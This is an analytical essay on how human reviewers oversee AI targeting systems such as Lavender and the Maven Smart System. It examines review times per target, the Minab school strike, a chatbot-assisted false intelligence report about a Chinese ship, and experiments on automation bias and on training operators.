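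On the public evidence, permissive orders and an accepted error rate explain more than overtrust does. The officers mostly describe what the army required of them, and they knew about the 10% error rate. Abraham later argued on the +972 podcast that the systems worked as they did because Israel's leaders had already lifted most restraints. Israel's choice of targets also supports this explanation. In the first five days, the military classed half of its targets as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. A source told +972 that the army could always link a floor of such a building to Hamas. Even if an analyst correctly confirmed that link, the air force could still bring down the whole tower.

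If, as the military says, its rules required an independent examination of every target in October 2023, officers who checked only for a male voice broke those rules. That would shift the blame from the people who wrote the orders to the officers who carried them out, and make overtrust a more plausible explanation.

### The records that would settle it

These explanations predict different things about documents that the military may hold:

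| Record | If officers trusted Lavender too much | If orders left nothing to check | If commanders accepted the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to officers | Require an independent check | Require only a check of the target's sex | May require either, but justify the choice by the error rate |
| Logs of what officers opened | Evidence was available, but officers skipped or overrode it | Officers did the required check and stopped | Depend on the instructions |
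| Accuracy checks | Officers assumed better results than the checks showed | Results made little difference to officers' work | Commanders knew the results and approved strikes on that basis |

The timing of any change in the length of checks would be especially useful for identifying its cause. The order is the likely cause if checks became short on the day the army authorised the lists, while complacency is more likely if they shortened gradually under unchanged instructions. B.'s account has elements of both, since he mentions a protocol and growing reliance on the machine.

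Investigators would also need the threshold used on each date, the definition of a militant that staff applied to the sample, and a later assessment of who was in the houses. They would need the rejected names as well, which may be hard to recover. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military had not kept candidate targets that its analysts rejected, which biased the Gospel's training. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

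## Maven Smart System: targets per hour and time per target

The 20-second figure for Lavender came from an officer describing his own work, but public figures for the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, are mostly counts of targets and strikes. Dividing hours by targets is not enough to show how long people spent on each one, because that also depends on staffing and procedures that the Pentagon has not published.

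### From sensor data to a fire order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Palantir, a software company, later built the Smart System, which covers most of the kill chain. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a later one. Together they give roughly this sequence:

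| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data on one map and highlights possible targets in images | Analysts review the highlighted images |
| Choose | Lists possible targets by type and ranks them by importance | Officers decide which are valid and which to pursue |
| Plan | Suggests a unit, a munition and a direction of attack | A commander selects an option |
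| Approve | Passes the request along the chain of command | The chain of command approves or refuses it |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists | Analysts examine the damage |

According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Maven automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after the approval step. This is approval control. When a commander sees a target, it may already have a rank, a munition and a unit ready to fire, so the commander may be thinking about how to attack it rather than whether it is a target at all.

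During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that three farm workers were on their way home in the vehicle. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person still had to judge it a threat. The published account does not establish what evidence the commander had or how long the decision took.

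### Twenty people and a thousand decisions an hour

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which has a reputation as the most efficient in American history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff.

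The two numbers may not be comparable, because the 20 are members of a cell and the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported one. At least 21 companies also helped to build Maven. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, measured progress by the efficiency of targeting, but hitting practice targets efficiently does not show that a team of 20 would notice a family living in a former barracks.

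Still, if both cells processed targets at the same rate, the newer one used about 99% less human time on each. Much of the time saved was probably clerical, since Probasco describes targeting without Maven as manual, inefficient and prone to error. But some of the 2,000 people may also have been checking one another's work, and the comparison does not distinguish time saved on clerical tasks from time saved on checking.

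Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, so the goal is not 1,000 attacks an hour. Probasco does not assign this workload to the 20-person cell, but combining the figures gives an idea of the pace:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 person-seconds per decision

If one person handles each decision, they have 72 seconds. If three people must each consider it, they have 24 seconds each. Even 24 seconds might be enough to notice that a supposed missile launcher is a bus, but even 72 seconds is too short to telephone another unit and ask whether a building is still in military use. The reviewers would therefore depend on evidence already on the screen.

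In 2024 C4ISRNET quoted an Army officer, Cogbill, as saying that a "target pass" with Maven took less than a minute. This seems to mean the time for a target's details to travel from one part of the chain to another. That is elapsed time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent examining the target. Five people could each have studied it for most of that minute, or one person could have clicked through it in three seconds.

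### The number of attacks in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which draws on military fact sheets and statements. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. That averages about 340 a day over 38 days, roughly a third of the first day's number.

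The figure of more than 13,500 counts strikes, and some targets may have needed more than one. The Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz* reports it from written testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. The Daily Alert quotes Cooper as saying these results were achieved "in coordination with the Israel Defense Forces", so the total may include Israeli strikes.

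Maven's share of this work is uncertain. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the operation had "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strike missions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). That could mean Maven proposed the targets, or that staff used it to plan attacks on targets they already had. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) claims that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes, but it cites a Reuters article from 20 March, before American forces had reached that total.

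Usage figures don't show how many targets staff process per hour or how long they spend on each one either. Breaking Defense reports that classified use rose by 89% in a month and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, but staff also use Maven to summarise intelligence reports. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use it, but that total doesn't show how many of them review targets.

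### Estimating review time from a strike count

Suppose 25 reviewers are on duty around the clock on a day when the military attacks 1,000 targets. Together they work 25 × 24 × 60 = 36,000 person-minutes, or 36 person-minutes per target, which is 30 times the 72 seconds in the earlier calculation. This would take 75 people working eight-hour shifts, which is not a large number for a headquarters running a war.

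The 25 reviewers are an assumption, and the result changes a great deal with different assumptions:

| Reviewers on duty | Targets they must review that day | People who must check each target | Time per person per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 25 | 1,000 | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 25 | 2,000, of which they reject half | 1 | 18 minutes |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1 | 36 minutes |
| 25 | 100, because staff approved the other 900 earlier | 1 | 6 hours |

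Every row ends in 1,000 attacks, but the longest review takes about 50 times as long as the shortest. Time per target can also vary widely around the average. For example, with 36,000 person-minutes available, reviewers could spend one minute on each of 900 targets and almost six hours on each of the other 100.

The last row may most closely match the first day of strikes in Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called that day's attacks the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. A missile base can stay in one place for decades, and analysts may have studied it long before anyone used Maven to plan the attack. But earlier work can go out of date, and outdated work is a leading explanation for the first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab.

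Air strikes follow a slower schedule than artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that American doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, including about 24 hours for developing and nominating targets. A separate process handles targets that appear unexpectedly, but only a few aircraft are normally on call for it. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour concerned firing units on a battlefield, so it is a poor guide to how long staff spent on a fixed site in Iran. The longer schedule does not guarantee a careful check, because staff can spend the three days on matters such as refuelling and radio frequencies without rechecking what is inside the building.

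The strike count is therefore weak evidence for either side. Critics cannot infer from 1,000 targets a day that officers approved them in seconds, but the Pentagon needs more than the fact that a person approved each one to answer those critics. To work out the review time, investigators would need the number of reviewers, the number of rejected targets, the date of the last full check on each target and logs of what people opened.

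### Time pressure and reliance on advice

Time pressure may not make reviewers defer to the machine more. A hurried person might accept its answer, but might also ignore it and go with a first impression. In Tatasciore and Loft's study, time pressure made people worse at catching an automated adviser's errors, but in Rosbach's study it did not make pathologists defer to wrong advice more often.

In an experiment published in *Human Factors*, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had people look for forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice first, people performed worse in the shorter time, with or without an aid. If hurried people had simply followed the highly reliable aid, it should have protected their performance. In a second experiment, the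 aid gave its advice after people had inspected the image, and the shorter time harmed only those working alone.

The results may be mixed partly because time pressure leaves people less time to take in the advice as well as less time to check it. The effect on attacks also depends on what happens when time runs out. Under approval control, an officer who has not finished checking can leave the target unapproved, in which case the pressure reduces the number of attacks. But if superiors expect a certain number of targets by the end of the shift, the officer has a reason to approve it.

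These experiments measured time in seconds, and none had targeting staff work through hundreds of cases in a shift. They give little basis for predicting what would happen if a review shrank from an hour to ten minutes. In that case, officers may mainly lose the chance to request a new satellite image or call someone who knows the area. An officer who skips these checks for lack of time does not necessarily trust the machine more than before.

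### Whether speed frees time for judgment

Supporters of Maven argue that faster software gives people more time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staff who plan air operations by copying data between spreadsheets and slides and struggle to keep the versions consistent. A version error can put the wrong building on a target list. Software that did the copying and kept the versions consistent would free staff for tasks that need human judgment. Stanley told the conference that machines should process data quickly while a human analyses the situation, and that this would "drastically reduce the errors".

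The argument is sound if the number of targets stays the same. Suppose that a team has 6,000 person-minutes a day and that each target takes 60 of them, 50 for clerical work and 10 for judgment. The team can process 100 targets. New software then cuts the clerical work to 5 minutes per target:

| Targets per day | Total time per target | Time left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
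| 400 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

At 100 targets a day, people have more than five times as long to think about each target as they did before. At 400 they have the same time as before, and at 1,000 they have less than half. The software is the same in all three cases, and commanders determine how much time people have when they set the number of targets or the size of the staff.

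There are reasons to expect commanders to choose more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is one expert's opinion, but it fits the Army's goals, which specified decisions per hour and the size of the cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list risks that include pressure to cut the time or people for complex judgments, less cross-checking, and automation bias. They expect the effect on civilians to depend largely on how well leaders manage the systems and the human oversight of them.

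### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study is an attempt to find out what happened to civilians once Maven was in use. Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, compared the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

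| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52 per strike.

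That rise is less certain than the increase in strikes. The rounded shares correspond to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, a difference of 6 percentage points. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 17 points, so chance could account for it.

Other changes make it hard to attribute either increase to Maven. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required American forces there to have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use more contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without new software. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military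 Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published jointly with the study, acknowledges these factors.

The counts are disputed. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 deaths since 2007 (The Intercept, 2020). The new study's minimum for four of those years is 104, so Airwars has evidently revised its records or its method. The official figure is hard to believe, but researchers who rely on local reports may also miss deaths or count fighters as civilians, and the quality of reporting may have changed between the two periods.

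The study therefore does not establish that Maven caused additional deaths, but it does justify the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The rate of harm did not visibly fall, as it might have after a large gain in precision, although looser rules could have hidden an improvement. As evidence on the supporters' argument, the Somalia findings are at least consistent with the second and third rows of the table, in which the military uses faster targeting to attack more often.

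The Maven of 2017 was also a much weaker system. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Both sets of figures are too old to apply to the software used in Iran. A better test of the current system would compare strikes made with and without it, in the same period and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

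## The Minab school strike and a false cargo report in the Iran war

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and American intelligence data still classified it as military. During the same war, an American analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the resulting false report almost led US forces to board the ship.

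At Minab, staff may have missed an outdated record because no software warned them about it, which would be an error of omission. In the case of the false cargo report, the analyst seems to have accepted a machine's wrong answer, which is an error of commission. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike, and much of what the public knows about both cases comes from anonymous officials.

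### The strike and the number of dead

Airwars (2026) reconstructs the morning in Minab from dozens of sources. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. When the war began, the school closed and called parents to collect their children, but many parents had half an hour or less before the attack. A surviving teacher said the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area too.

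The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings in September. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from the attack on the base. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report, so it is not an ally of Tehran.

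If the missiles went where someone had aimed them, the mistake happened earlier, when people chose and reviewed the target.

Estimates of the death toll have fallen since the first weeks:

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not specified |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
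| UN mission, September | At least 156 | Most |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The lower figures are more reliable. Airwars has a name for each of the 157, and its previous minimum was 152 because it looks for independent sources before accepting names from an official list. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain why the early counts were too high. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month fetus and 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, although press reports often call the building a girls' school.

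### How a school stayed on the target list

*Technological Warfare and The Human Cost* (Abdallah, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the school building was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The school was one of more than 30 with the same name for families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Teaching officers' children did not make the school a lawful target.

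Satellite images showed the building's change of use, with new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an American analyst had identified the building as a school in a 2019 note, but had left the note in a software tool with no link to the target database.

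The Defense Intelligence Agency runs that database, MIDB, and is behind schedule on its replacement, MARS. According to press reports on the military's preliminary inquiry, as summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026), the agency supplied outdated data, which Central Command officers used to create the coordinates for the strike. The laws of war required the officers to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military.

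Former military officials told Albergotti in interviews how the military usually checks a fixed site of this kind. Central Command keeps a list of targets that American staff have compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have computer-vision software compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab.

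The three checks were not independent, so they gave less protection than their number suggests. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will find nothing wrong with attacking it, and neither will a reviewer who reads the same description. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem when two radars reported the same false missile. The image comparison could have exposed the mistake, but a reviewer needed a reason to be suspicious before requesting it, and the best reason would have come from the comparison itself.

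In July, three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". They believed that ignoring the warnings had contributed directly to the school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also draws on CNN's reporting and describes the review as delayed.

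### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon had also dismantled much of a programme meant to prevent such mistakes. It began the programme in 2022 and hired about 166 people for it. Allam (2026) explains in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

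If it takes one hour to check a target against recent images and public maps, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about 12 working days, while one person would need 125. The first day's attacks followed months or years of planning, so ten people would have had time to do at least a basic check of the whole list. One person would have had to choose which targets to check, and might not have chosen a building that the database placed inside a naval base.

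Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They were judging its general effect, which does not prove that it would have saved the school, but a specialist whose job was to map the civilians around the base would have had a direct reason to look for a school.

The cuts may also make later mistakes harder to study. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Without good records of whom past strikes killed, nobody can calculate how often reviewers approve a wrong target.

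### Missing a warning or ignoring one

Maven combines so much intelligence that its users might well expect it to warn them when the information on a target is years old. Any officer at Minab who took the absence of a warning to mean that the information was current made an error of omission, similar to those Skitka's students made when their aid failed to alert them to an event.

Later changes to Maven make this explanation plausible. After the strike, its developers added functions that reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that it had not done this well enough before. But the changes do not show that anyone had relied on Maven for these checks.

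According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, officers may have made an error of commission by accepting a wrong recommendation when they could have looked at recent images. CNN's sources instead say that the software gave a correct warning and people disregarded it.

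| What staff may have done | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current | Error of omission |
| Accepted Maven's recommendation without checking the available images | Error of commission |
| Saw a warning about old intelligence but skipped the check to save time | Disregard of a correct output |
| Checked everything they could open, none of which mentioned the school | Failure of the database rather than the reviewers |

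More than one row may apply, because many people handled the target at different times. An official building the target list could have dismissed an alert months before the war. If the alert was not passed on with the target, the officers who planned the attack in Maven would have relied on an entry that showed no sign of it.

The word "expediency" suggests that officials disregarded a correct warning to save time, rather than out of algorithm aversion, which can look the same. An official can believe that a record is probably out of date and still decide that checking it would take too long, much as some Israeli officers reportedly accepted Lavender's error rate. Training that raised or lowered people's trust in the software would not change that decision.

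The 2019 note is weak evidence of automation bias, because a reviewer could hardly have consulted a note in an unconnected tool. The satellite images and business listings are better evidence, if reviewers had the time and permission to look at them.

### The case against blaming AI

Some writers argue that the search for a software failure is a distraction. Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They say these people overlooked small changes in satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They add that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab base was neither. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials considered the error a common human one and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In November,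 former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the database had been wrong for years before the attack. Officers who planned it on paper from the same entry could have bombed the same building. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. Crootof attributes both to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous facts in line with what one already believes.

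Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on the information it is given. Software might have detected the walls if it compared old and new images, but it would have repeated the mistake if it took the building's category from the old database. The second case is roughly what happened, if Bloomberg's report about the recommendation is correct.

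The software may also have had an effect, even if the mistake in the database was human. Albergotti himself explains that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes, and he worries that reviewers may feel pressure to approve targets without enough time to vet them. An old entry does more harm when staff can quickly turn it and a thousand other entries into attacks. Crootof accepts that AI can spread bad data faster and that people defer to machines, but she holds the Pentagon responsible for designing a process that allowed these risks.

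Her argument is more convincing. The public evidence best supports the explanation that the record was outdated and people failed to re-verify it, and people were responsible for both. Automation bias may have made the reviewers less curious about the building, but nobody has published evidence of what any of them saw or believed.

### What the Pentagon has not released

The military began a full investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. On 19 May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a 13 July letter demanding the complete, unredacted findings and a plan to prevent it from happening again. The letter still cited a toll of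 at least 175 and suggested that Minab could be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

The government has also avoided accepting responsibility. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and the government did not answer the UN mission's requests for information and meetings. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its finding is not binding and does not identify which officers knew what, which a criminal court would need to establish.

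The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon officials insist that people make every decision to strike. But that does not establish whether the person had any reason to doubt the target. Investigators would need to know which system put the site forward, whether an alert about its age appeared, who dismissed it, and whether the officer who approved the attack could see the dismissal. Logs showing which images and files reviewers opened would help distinguish an error of omission from a failure of the database.

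### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence on a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Staff receive more public information about nearby civilian activity. Central Command has also strengthened its procedure for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

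These changes address the Minab mistake fairly directly, because a reviewer no longer has to become suspicious before a target is checked against public information. They also create a new opportunity for errors of omission, because users who know that Maven looks for outdated intelligence have more reason to treat an unflagged target as safe to strike.

That risk may be worth taking, as long as people act on the flags. Suppose that ten buildings on a target list have become schools or clinics, and that reviewers working without flags would miss six of them. New software flags eight of the ten, and the reviewers stop examining unflagged buildings. If they investigate every flag, only two of the ten stay on the list. But if they dismiss half of the flags to save time, four flagged buildings stay on the list along with the two that the software missed, the same total as without the software.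 CNN's account suggests that dismissed warnings were part of the problem at Minab, so requiring someone to resolve each flag before an attack could matter as much as better detection.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a barracks is now a clinic, someone still has to change the original record. Otherwise the next person who uses the database may not see the discovery, as happened with the 2019 note. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

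### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report. CNN's four anonymous sources said the report had identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence on the cargo. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, when the forces were already preparing to intercept the ship.

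This was not a decision to use lethal force, though armed sailors boarding a Chinese ship in wartime could have started a fight. It is relevant because a machine helped to produce a false report of a threat, and people began to act on it. The suspected error at Minab was the opposite, a real change that may have gone unnoticed because there was no warning.

The accounts leave some doubt about how much the chatbot contributed to the error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes a false report "produced with the help of artificial intelligence", which could mean that the chatbot invented the nuclear connection or that the analyst misread a vaguer answer. The case for automation bias is stronger if the chatbot stated the connection outright and the analyst could have checked it against the original intelligence. The right answer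 about this cargo may have been "I don't know", which people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments rarely gave once they had AI advice.

Unlike the analyst, the officers who prepared the boarding had no reason to think they were trusting a machine, unless the intelligence report they acted on disclosed the use of a chatbot. Israeli commanders reportedly also received AI findings that were not labelled as such. An officer who would question a chatbot's answer may accept the same answer from a colleague, so an AI error can become more persuasive as it moves up the chain of command.

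Someone did catch this error, though the public accounts do not explain how. The conditions for catching it were probably better than at Minab. The officials were considering a single ship rather than more than a thousand targets in a day, and a mistake would have meant a confrontation with China, so they had both the time and a strong motive to look again. CNN's sources knew the report was false because someone had checked it. A false report that nobody checked might never come to light, so this near miss does not show how often analysts pass on a chatbot's mistakes.

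## Training operators to catch the machine's errors

After an accident with an automated weapon, an obvious remedy is better operator training. Instructors can warn operators about automation bias, teach them how the software works and fails, expose them to failures during practice, or build enough skill that they could do the task without the machine. Some evidence supports each approach, but the controlled experiments mostly tested students and doctors. The US Army's reform of Patriot training after 2003 is the best-documented military attempt.

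### Experiencing failures in practice

In an experiment published in 2008 by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed the system's faults. Some participants received false diagnoses during training, while others only learned that the aid could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But according to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants still made an error of commission by following a wrong diagnosis.

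Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different failure, in which the aid missed a fault. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, in two four-hour sessions. The students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand, and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten practice faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. In a 100-minute test afterwards, it missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

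| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were tiny (the 18% is two of 11 people), but chance is unlikely to explain the gap at the first missed fault. The gap had closed by the second, apparently because the untrained group had learned the same lesson from the first. Such training therefore lets operators first experience a failure in the classroom rather than on the job. That could be very valuable to a missile crew, whose first experience of a failure might otherwise be the loss of a friendly aircraft.

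The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. By the end of the test, everyone had worked through two faults that the aid missed, but most still believed its next diagnosis. The reverse also seemed to hold in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, where people who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. A Patriot crew that has practised with false missile tracks may therefore be no more alert to a real missile that the computer fails to flag.

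Thorough checking did not guarantee a correct decision either. Of the 17 students who followed the false diagnosis, about a fifth (three or four) had first opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Only six students caught the error, so even if all six had also opened all those readings, at least a third of the students who made a complete check still accepted the false diagnosis.

To catch an error, an operator has to open the right information, notice that it contradicts the machine, and believe it over the machine. Suppose training raises the share of operators who open the right information from 50% to 90%, but only 60% of those who open it recognise the problem and act on it. The share of errors caught would rise from 30% to 54%, and would reach only 60% even if every operator opened the right information.

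Checking still matters. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings when diagnosing earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Careful people may also be better at diagnosis, which may partly explain the difference.

### Warnings and lessons about AI

Warning people about automation bias is much cheaper. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission by about a third but did not reduce errors of omission. Skitka tested the students straight after training, so the experiment did not show whether the effect lasted. It also counted only their errors, so the warned students may have ignored more correct instructions too.

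Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, but it does not support the stronger view that instruction is useless.

A longer course may not eliminate the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

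| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases in which the physician's first choice was correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on the sound cases, its first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of participants consulted it. The effect was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

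The trial shows that training did not make the physicians immune, but it cannot show whether training helped, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation.

The result probably applies better to intelligence analysts than to weapons crews. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo also works with text and can often consult other sources. The physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds by Hawley's account and about a minute by the British one.

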